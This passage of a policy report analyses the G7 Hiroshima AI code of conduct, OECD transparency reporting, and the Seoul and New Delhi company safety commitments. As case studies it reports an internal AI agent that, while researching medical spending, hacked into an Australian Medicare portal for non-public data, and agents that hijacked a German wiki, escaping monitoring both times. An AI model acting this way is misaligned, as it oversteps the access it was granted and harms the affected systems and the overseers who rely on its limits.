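The word "must" occurs once in the code, in a sentence about states' existing human rights obligations. The provisions for developers mostly use "should", and often "are encouraged to". In a few places organisations "commit" to something, although only governments adopted the text. "Appropriate" occurs more than 30 times, and in most cases the developer judges what is appropriate.

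The code sets no capability thresholds. It lists hacking as a risk but does not describe a level of hacking ability at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. Ministers at Seoul tried to begin defining such thresholds seven months later. The code also sets no deadlines, either for starting to apply it or for any single task under it.

The code also does not define an advanced system, beyond referring to the "most advanced" models. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think this probably reflects a wish to keep up with the technology, and the code does apply to the frontier models of 2026 as naturally as to those of 2023. The EU's AI Act, a binding law, instead sets stricter duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold will become outdated, but a company can work out whether its model exceeds it. Under the Hiroshima code, a developer whose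 model is slightly behind the best can argue that the G7 did not mean to include it.

The G7 allowed that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to the actions. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same conduct by the same company while both applying the code correctly.

### Did OpenAI break the code in the Medicare case?

An incident in June 2026 shows how much this wording leaves open to interpretation. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

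Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent, without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

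So 83 days passed between the breach and the email, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company "took way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

It is fair to hold OpenAI to the code. In April 2025 it was in the first group of organisations to publish a report on how they apply it, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy.

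Under the relevant action, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents", including information on security and safety risks and "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities", a phrase that describes the Medicare case well. They should share this information "with relevant public authorities, as appropriate". Services Australia was clearly a relevant authority, and the drafters did not limit the phrase to authorities in G7 countries.

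OpenAI did share the information, though. It described the flaw, set out what its model had done and offered a briefing. A claim that it breached the code would have to rely on the delay or the choice of inbox, and the action covers neither. A company can "work towards" a goal and still take 83 days. OpenAI could also argue that it acted responsibly by reviewing the evidence before alarming a government. The wording therefore supports a criticism of OpenAI, but not a finding that it broke the code.

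If the G7 had asked developers to warn an affected authority within a fixed period, such as 72 hours after documenting an incident, OpenAI would have been in breach by mid-August, regardless of how "responsible" is interpreted.

Other parts of the code don't settle the matter either. The action on monitoring covers the period "after deployment", and OpenAI could say that it never released this agent. The action on testing may offer a better case. Tests should take place in secure environments, and an agent that could reach a foreign government's server and break into it was not in one, in any ordinary sense. But this requirement concerns tests that look for risks, and it is unclear from the documents whether the June run was one of these.

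A company would be easier to fault for not disclosing an incident than for disclosing it late. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI failed to disclose another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Even in that case, OpenAI could cite the code's phrase "as appropriate" in its defence.

### Why the wording is so broad

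The G7's seven countries and the EU had very different laws on AI in 2023 and did not intend to give them up. The EU was finishing its AI Act, while Japan and the US preferred a lighter approach to help economic growth. CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* notes that the G7's statements that year did not attempt to harmonise members' approaches. The G7 aimed for interoperability, meaning that national rules should be compatible enough for a company to work under all of them. Because members' laws differed, a precise code would have contradicted some of them.

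The drafters also expected the code to be temporary. They asked developers to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". European Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová said it would be a bridge until regulation was in place (Gulf Today, 2023).

The code's breadth has had some benefits, since a government can borrow from a general text without taking on another country's legal system. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (CSIS, 2024) reports that members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act said the code had directly inspired some of the Act's sections.

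The same CSIS paper puts the objection most bluntly, calling the 11 principles "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" as they stand. Habuka and Socol de la Osa view the code more favorably and find that it overlaps a great deal with what G7 members were already doing, but they too conclude that it "lacks the material specificity" to guide developers in practice. The argument is that if a text is so broad that nobody can fail to comply with it, the public learns nothing from a company's promise to follow it.

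This goes slightly too far, because a developer that released a major model with no testing, no transparency report and no published policy would have failed to meet the code on any reading. But the code cannot be used to identify a developer that makes some effort and still does too little, which is the more likely problem among companies that have publicly endorsed it.

Differences in national law also explain only part of the vagueness. They are a good reason to leave copyright and privacy to each jurisdiction, but not to omit a deadline for incident reports, since a voluntary deadline would not have overridden anyone's law. Another possible explanation is that voluntary codes can have legal effects later. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that codes like this one can serve as a reference in private contracts and influence decisions about civil liability. A government that wanted to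 protect its companies from lawsuits would have had a reason to keep numbers out, though there is no public evidence that any government argued this.

The G7 could still add the missing detail, because it called the code a "living document" that it would review and update as necessary. CSIS urged it to do so by February 2025, in time for the code to shape the more detailed rules the EU was preparing under the AI Act. Habuka and Socol de la Osa proposed a glossary, standard formats for transparency reports and a clear format for sharing information about incidents. CAIDP's timeline of the process, which runs to March 2026, lists a new version of the questionnaire that developers answer about the code, but no revision of the code itself.

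## How does reporting under the Hiroshima code work, and what do the reports show?

The G7's Hiroshima code mostly leaves developers to decide how much testing, monitoring and security is appropriate. Since February 2025, developers have been able to explain those decisions publicly by answering a questionnaire about how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from them about how companies organise their safety work, but much less about how well that work goes.

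### From questionnaire to publication

Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI systems can answer the questionnaire, although the G7 wrote the code for developers. They must be in a country that belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works with the OECD, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

The first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). One section covered how an organisation identifies risks, and another covered how it manages them, including information security. Four others covered public documentation, internal governance and incidents, the marking of AI-generated content, and safety research. The last covered benefits to society, such as support for digital literacy. Every section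 except the last corresponded to at least two of the code's 11 actions. For example, the section on identifying risks drew on the actions on testing, sharing information, security and technical standards.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to attest that its information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge, answer every question, and complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months. Some organisations have answered "not applicable" to several questions. The OECD's staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that every question has an answer, and that the links work. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but they do not assess the substance of the answers.

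The OECD publishes the report in full. If the organisation has also committed to the Hiroshima code, the OECD lists it, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand". This gives companies a recognised way to sign up to the code, which the G7 did not include in the code itself. The OECD does not score the reports, and it states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

An organisation can lose its listing if it misses the yearly update or ignores a request for more information. It can also be removed if "it is found" that the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. The OECD does not specify who would make that finding. Since its own staff do not check the substance of the reports, the evidence would presumably have to come from a journalist, a researcher or a government.

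The requirement to update reports yearly has been loose in practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all published reports on 15 April 2025 but did not publish their next ones until 2 October 2026, more than 17 months later. They had a reasonable excuse, because the OECD was redesigning the questionnaire in spring 2026. Elsewhere in its wording, the OECD only "invites" organisations to update their reports annually.

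### From the pilot to the second round

The plan to monitor the code dates from the Trento Declaration of March 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries then tested a draft of the reporting framework, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The G7 finalised the framework's questions at the end of the year, and the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

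Nineteen organisations reported in time for the first publication that spring. One more reported in May, and another five, including Amazon and the Indian company Infosys, reported between October and December, bringing the total to 25.

The OECD's 2025 study, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations. It came out in September, before the last five had reported. *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD's page for new participants, incorrectly says that the study analysed all 25 reports.

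The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it. On 2 October the OECD published reports from 31 organisations, 16 of which had also taken part in the first round. Nine of the 31 are French, including RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. The first round had no French participants, so France's G7 presidency seems to have helped with recruitment. Four more organisations reported in November, but by the end of that month fewer than half of those that pledged in May had published a report.

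### Which frontier developers report?

Most of the best-known American developers have reported at least once. The table is based on the OECD's public list as of 30 November 2026, and the page counts come from an appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

| Developer | First-round report | Version 2.0 report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025, 10 pages | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | April 2025, 30 pages | October 2026 |
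| Microsoft | April 2025, 60 pages | October 2026 |
| Google | April 2025, 28 pages | Probably October 2026 |
| Amazon | October 2025, 23 pages | Pledged, not yet published |
| Cohere | None | October 2026 |
| Mistral AI | None | Pledged, not yet published |
| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

(One American entry from October 2026 is hard to attribute but is most likely Google's.)

Meta and xAI have not reported, although both are eligible. No Chinese developer has reported either. Chinese companies are not eligible because China is not a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI and does not adhere to the OECD recommendation.

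Companies in some countries that officially support the process through its Friends Group are also ineligible to report. In January 2026, when the group had 57 countries and one region (it has grown since), Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the countries fell outside the eligibility rules, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, might qualify through their EU membership. Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the questionnaire to the whole group.

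Alongside the Friends Group of governments, Japan founded a Partners' Community of international organisations and companies to help those governments and encourage developers to report. It had 27 members at the time, and most of the AI developers and deployers among them had reported. But fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire had answered it.

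### OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first reports nine minutes apart, and the two could hardly look more different.

The first question was how the organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", a phrase the G7 used in the code without defining it. OpenAI answered with two thresholds from its safety framework in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It must put safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches "High" capability in a category of risk, and before further developing one that reaches "Critical" capability.

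This is more precise than anything in the code, because it links a test result to a decision. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Readers also need a separate document to find out what a model must be able to do to count as "High". The rest of the answer is closer to boilerplate. OpenAI lists eight areas of risk, from national security to fairness, and explains that it rates risks by likelihood and impact.

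Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. All but about six of the company's 39 answers are pointers of this kind.

Anthropic may be disclosing just as much overall, since the hub it links to has substance. The hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes three channels through which staff can raise safety concerns, including an anonymous one for suspected violations of the company's safety framework. But Anthropic says in the report that it updates the hub whenever it releases a model. Someone who follows a link today therefore sees today's policy and cannot learn from the report what the policy was in April 2025. If a company weakened a safeguard in the meantime, a report made of links would look the same.

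On testing, OpenAI gave details that outsiders could check. It wrote that more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had looked for faults in GPT-4o before its release. It also named organisations that had tested its models, including the US and British government institutes and two independent labs, METR and Apollo. Anthropic again referred readers to its hub.

Both companies answered "yes" when asked if they use incident reports to identify risks. The question was yes-or-no, so the answers don't show how many incidents they had, how serious these were or how soon anyone outside heard about them. In a later answer, Anthropic mentioned an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An outsider can confirm that the agreement exists, but not how often the companies use it.

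The questionnaire lists the kinds of information a developer might publish about its models, such as the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, limitations, and effects on society. Anthropic stated that its public documentation includes all of them. Anyone can easily check this claim against the document Anthropic published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time.

A specific answer can also give outsiders a definite question to ask a company later, which a vaguer answer would not. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it evaluates advanced AI agents in real time, with monitoring systems that "track and enforce safe behavior". In June 2026, 14 months after that statement, one of its internal agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The statement may still have been true when OpenAI made it, but either the real-time monitoring did not cover that agent or it failed to stop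 the break-in.

### What the OECD found

For its analysis, the OECD compared what the first 20 organisations had written under each of the seven headings. It called the results preliminary.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that practices differed with organisations' size and business model. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Organisations with highly capable models reported thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, such as OpenAI's. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Many organisations worked with academics and governments, but contact with civil society was less developed.

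The clearest gap was in marking AI-generated content. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but watermarks and similar technical tools were rare outside a few large firms, even though one of the code's actions is devoted to them.

The OECD had not verified any of the reports when it published the study, so it overstated its evidence by announcing that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure (OECD, 2025). Its evidence was only that developers described such steps. The finding about watermarks is probably more reliable than the favourable ones, because companies have little reason to understate what they do.

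It is also hard to know how much the code influenced the practices in the reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, notes that companies emphasised the influence of EU legislation on their governance of AI. Some of the practices may therefore exist because a binding law requires them, or soon will.

### Can anyone compare the reports?

The G7 wanted the reports to make companies' precautions comparable, but Bogen and colleagues conclude that the first 24 mostly don't. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published their study with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The researchers read the reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 replies to a survey.

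The reports run from 9 to 60 pages, but length is a poor guide to effort or importance. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea submitted 14 pages, while Anthropic submitted 10. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers, which put AI systems to use. A third of the reports relied heavily on links.

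More seriously, organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. A customer choosing between two AI suppliers could learn that both do red-teaming and have an AI risk committee, but not which is safer.

Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which encourages a company to confirm that it has a policy without elaborating. They also found that some companies under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, preferring to direct readers to documents they had already prepared for the public.

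Their study has limits too. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, which probably reached people who already follow AI policy. Even in this group, about half knew of the framework but not in detail, so general awareness is likely to be lower. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the ten co-authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business before the study came out. The study's criticism of large companies' reports suggests that these ties did not soften its findings much.

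Participants are more positive, mainly because of the benefits inside their organisations. Several told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. They could also compare themselves with their peers. Some used the report to reassure clients, prepare for regulation or signal support for international norms.

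The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to report, recommends publication both as insurance against future problems and as a management tool. It cites the Japanese telecoms company NTT, which treats managing AI risk as an area where firms should collaborate rather than compete. Collaboration makes sense for sharing techniques that prevent accidents, but it is harder to sustain when the information would show that one company's model is more dangerous than another's.

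These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from organisations that volunteered. It is also of little use for judging frontier risk, because a company can improve communication between its lawyers and engineers and still release a model too early.

Participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports because they say it would penalise honesty and discourage others. A company that admitted to a failed test would indeed look worse than one that kept quiet. But if nobody can tell a good report from a poor one, careful companies get no credit. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies may resist better comparisons because these would expose gaps in their practices.

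### Does version 2.0 help?

In version 2.0, the OECD kept the questionnaire's seven sections but changed some of the questions and the answer format. The first version relied mostly on free text, while the new one combines multiple choice with written answers, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). Model developers, application developers and deployers can each concentrate on the questions that suit their role. The OECD (2026) says it also updated the questionnaire to cover AI agents and linked it to a catalogue of safety tools, so that organisations can name the ones they use. Organisations from seven countries tested the new version. Microsoft, one of the companies that answer the questionnaire, says it took part in the informal OECD task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia.

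The main purpose was to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms. One worry is that a questionnaire simple enough for a start-up will not be demanding enough for a company that trains frontier models. Only about five of the 35 organisations that had reported by the end of November develop frontier models, including Cohere, which is a borderline case.

The first round, before version 2.0, already included a school and three organisations with fewer than ten employees. Smaller firms and service providers struggled with questions about training data and research that made little sense for them. Separate roles should fix this without excusing OpenAI from anything. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter questionnaire for organisations that could not manage the full one, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for everyone else. The OECD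 instead chose a single framework with different roles, which could work just as well if the questions for model developers are demanding.

Multiple-choice questions make frontier developers' answers easier to compare and prevent companies from answering with a link to their website. But a ticked box about incidents would be no more informative than the "yes" that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2025. It would be more useful to ask how many serious incidents a developer had in the past year, which of its models had crossed a risk threshold, and who outside the company had tested them. Bogen and colleagues asked for more numbers and for information about independent audits. The OECD mentioned neither when it announced the new version.

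The wider membership probably does not weaken the framework as a check on frontier developers. The bigger risk is that the G7 will treat the number of reports as a sign of success, even though a report from a transport company does not make up for a missing one from Meta. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026. It would be better to analyse the frontier developers separately, because an average across organisations as different as OpenAI, a Korean school and the Paris metro would not describe any of them.

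## What did companies pledge at the Seoul and New Delhi summits?

Governments wrote the Hiroshima code and developers could then choose whether to follow it, but at the AI summits companies made their own promises. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to decide in advance how much risk was too much, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. At New Delhi in February 2026, 13 companies made two promises, one about usage data and the other about languages.

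### Bletchley Park and testing before release

The first summit produced an understanding that governments would help to test new models. On 2 November 2023, a day after the Bletchley Declaration, a smaller group of governments met company leaders. The UK government, which hosted the summit, published the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, along with the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the declaration but was not in this group.

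The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They wanted tests before and after release. Governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to build their own ability to test, and to share results with other countries where people would use the model. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute for this purpose and wanted it to be ready for the models due in 2024.

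The UK government presented this as a move away from letting companies alone determine whether their models were safe. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) go further in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, writing that countries and companies agreed to state-led testing before deployment. The published wording is weaker. No company promised in it to hand over a model by a certain date, and the participants did not settle what would happen if a government found a serious danger a week before a launch. Presumably the developer would still decide what to do. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers did agree at Bletchley to give access before release, though three reportedly had not done so by late April 2024.

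### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. AGORA, an online archive of policy documents, holds a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain the main logic.

Companies first pledged to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". They firmly promised to do this before release, but before or during training only when they find it appropriate. This leaves a gap, because a model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it or if the company's own staff use it. The assessments should consider what the model can do, how people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, "as appropriate", results from independent testers and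 the companies' home governments.

The next step is to set thresholds, the points at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They should take advice from "trusted actors", which may include their home governments.

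Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish between capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and risk thresholds, which limit how much risk is acceptable. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled because they start from the harm itself. Risk thresholds are also much harder to apply. A company can test whether its model explains a laboratory technique correctly, but nobody has good statistics on AI-assisted biological attacks. The Seoul signatories may use either kind, or base their thresholds on safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

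Companies must then explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights from theft. They must also set out what they will do if a model's risks reach a threshold. They may continue developing or deploying the model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

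This last promise is the strongest in the text. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, singled it out for praise in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to improve their methods, give named people responsibility and enough resources, and explain what part outsiders play. They must be open with the public about all this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also had to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, held in February 2025. The Hiroshima code has no such deadline.

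A few developers already had safety frameworks. Anthropic had published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted one later that year. The two host governments got other companies to promise to do the same.

### What counts as a severe risk?

The Seoul signatories promised to set risk thresholds, which the Hiroshima code lacks, though it lists seven kinds of danger. The Seoul text does not list dangers such as biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, so each company chooses which risks are severe enough to need a threshold. Ministers gave examples of such risks in their own statement the next day, but the companies did not sign it.

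It is not clear that the signatories agreed on which risks would justify abandoning a model. In the British announcement, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was encouraged that industry was focusing on "the most pressing concerns", including disinformation, data security and bias. These are real problems, but a company seems unlikely to abandon a model over them. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, was excited that so many companies had agreed to set out "red lines". Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI, wanted the thresholds to be compatible across companies and countries. The text does not require this, so all 16 companies could set different thresholds and still keep their commitments.

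### Who signed?

| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

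Zhipu.ai's inclusion was a success for the hosts, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, noted that most Chinese companies were "conspicuously absent". The British government added four names to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). Two were Chinese, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both develop well-known Chinese models, are still not on it.

The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company without such a model has promised very little by signing. As with the Hiroshima code, a developer slightly behind its rivals can argue that its model isn't covered, even though the existence of a better model wouldn't make it any less useful to a terrorist.

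### An example: help with a biological weapon

In a hypothetical case, a signatory's safety framework includes a threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it substantially helps someone with basic biology training who is trying to make such a weapon. The company plans to release a new model in a month.

A company has to assess the model first, but it designs the assessment itself. It can compare volunteers who use the model with volunteers who use only a search engine, or it can just give the model a virology exam. It can test the model with its refusals switched off, which shows what someone who stole the model could do with it, or only in the form customers will get. These choices can determine the result. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies have a conflict of interest and may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay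 below a threshold. The paper therefore recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

Outsiders may not know exactly where a company's thresholds are. OpenAI describes its thresholds in words, as capabilities that would increase existing routes to severe harm or open up new ones. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of AI. Anthropic instead kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations. It had good reason to keep the list private, since publishing the steps where attackers most need help would help them, and the Seoul text allows companies to withhold information that would increase risk. But the public then has to trust the company and the few bodies that have seen the list.

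If the company concludes that its model has crossed the threshold, it does not have to cancel the release, because the risk is intolerable only if it is not "adequately mitigated". To mitigate it, the company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and guard the weights more closely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar measures in companies' published frameworks, including safeguards against misuse and stronger protection against theft as models become more dangerous.

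The company then has to judge what risk is left. A patient attacker who tries 100 times may still get past a filter that stops 99 attempts out of 100. The signatories did not agree on a figure or a test for "adequately". If the company decides that the remaining risk is below its threshold, it can release the model without breaking the commitments.

If a company decides that the risk is still too high and that no safeguard will help, it must not release the model. This commitment has force because a company that published such a finding and released the model anyway would plainly have broken its promise. Under most of the Hiroshima code, no one could show a breach so clearly.

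Even then, the pledge has loopholes. The signatories did not define "deploy", so it is unclear whether the company may use the model internally. They also allowed their approaches to "evolve", provided that they publicly explain the changes. A company could therefore raise its threshold one week and release the model the next. The main thing preventing this is the embarrassment it would cause. The company also does not have to alert its government at any particular stage. It should share with "trusted actors" any details that are too sensitive to publish, but only as appropriate.

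Companies have come close to the risk limits they set for themselves. In spring 2025, Google reported that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had become notably better at helping with cyberattacks and had passed an "early warning alert threshold", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Such an alert is a sensible way to monitor how close a model is to a limit, as the Seoul text requires, because it gives the company time to prepare safeguards.

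### The two New Delhi pledges

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Thirteen companies signed. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Of these, only the seven foreign companies had signed at Seoul.

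In one pledge, the companies said they would develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the economy and publish "anonymized, aggregated insights" into how people use it by the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that India's government hopes this will help policymakers understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, and reduce the risks of technological change.

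The other pledge is to improve tests of how AI systems perform in different languages, cultures and practical uses, especially in the Global South (roughly, developing countries). The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress on both pledges through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, which is a G7 questionnaire, even though the G7 did not run the summit.

Neither pledge requires much of a company already active in the area. Anthropic began publishing an index of how people use its models in February 2025, a year before New Delhi, and had produced six editions by July 2026 from millions of anonymised conversations. It could keep the pledge on usage data by continuing to publish the index. That pledge has a date but no minimum content, so a company could probably satisfy it with a short report and a few charts. As described, the multilingual pledge has no target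 for the number of languages or for how well a model should do in them.

There is still a strong case for the pledge. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a massive step forward, because the tests that companies use now are much better in English than in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one standard test. Translating English tests does not solve the problem. For example, tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most of the West, so translated medical questions may leave out what Indian patients want to know about it. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests, independent organisations to run them, and companies to publish the results. They fear that without these changes the pledge could become a box-checking exercise.

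### Why the subject changed

The change of subject reflects India's priorities. Singh and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India write that earlier summits dealt with how to develop and govern frontier models safely, while India wanted to discuss using AI to help people whom existing technology serves badly. Both pledges are practical for a country with hundreds of millions of potential users and many languages. They also suit Indian industry. Sarvam used the summit to launch a model that handles 22 Indian languages, and better multilingual tests would help demonstrate what such models can do.

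The New Delhi commitments were also partly about status. Vaishnaw said that the initiative placed India "at the forefront of building a global south-led perspective on AI governance" (Digital Watch transcript, *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, 2026). He then called the company heads on stage to join Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Four Indian developers thus appeared as equals beside OpenAI and Google, although the Indian companies' models are not at the frontier as the Seoul signatories defined it.

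Critics see this as dilution. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people at New Delhi discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks did not reach the official outcome. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both Brakel and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was less critical. Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

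The obvious next steps after the Seoul summit were for companies to agree on a common list of severe risks, on thresholds that outsiders can compare, and on who should check the results. They agreed on none of these at New Delhi, although their models had become far more capable since Seoul.

Singh and colleagues disagree, arguing that development and access are not "secondary concerns to be addressed after the questions of safety". They have a point about the earlier texts. The Seoul commitments contain nothing about languages or jobs, and India was not among the governments that endorsed the Seoul Declaration. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* also welcomes data on real-world use as a way to hold the industry to account. The multilingual pledge may be more of a safety measure than it looks. If the filter in the biological weapons example works in English but fails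 in Tagalog, the company has not brought the risk below its threshold.

The seven foreign companies remain signatories of the Seoul commitments, and New Delhi added to their promises, so "dilution" is the wrong word if it means that they took back what they had promised. It is a fair description of the summit's priorities, though. The summit could have covered both Indian languages and biological weapons, since a third pledge on severe risks would have taken nothing away from the other two. India may have left it out to keep American support, since the US delegation was openly hostile to global governance of AI, but that is only a guess.

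The companies were willing to make new safety promises elsewhere. In September 2026, six Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed with the White House on a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

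## Have the pledges been kept?

Most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, and researchers who grade the G7 give its members high marks for their promises on digital technology. Both facts are weaker evidence than they seem. A company can publish a framework that omits much of what it promised, and even a complete framework may not change how the company tests and releases its models. There is more evidence on whether signatories published a document than on whether the document matches the pledge, and there is the least evidence on whether anyone's conduct changed.

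The New Delhi pledges are too recent to judge, because companies have until June 2027 to publish their data on how people use AI.

### Who published a safety framework?

Signatories of the Seoul commitments had until 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit began, to publish a framework. About a month later, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 companies. Ten were original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. xAI's framework was only a draft.

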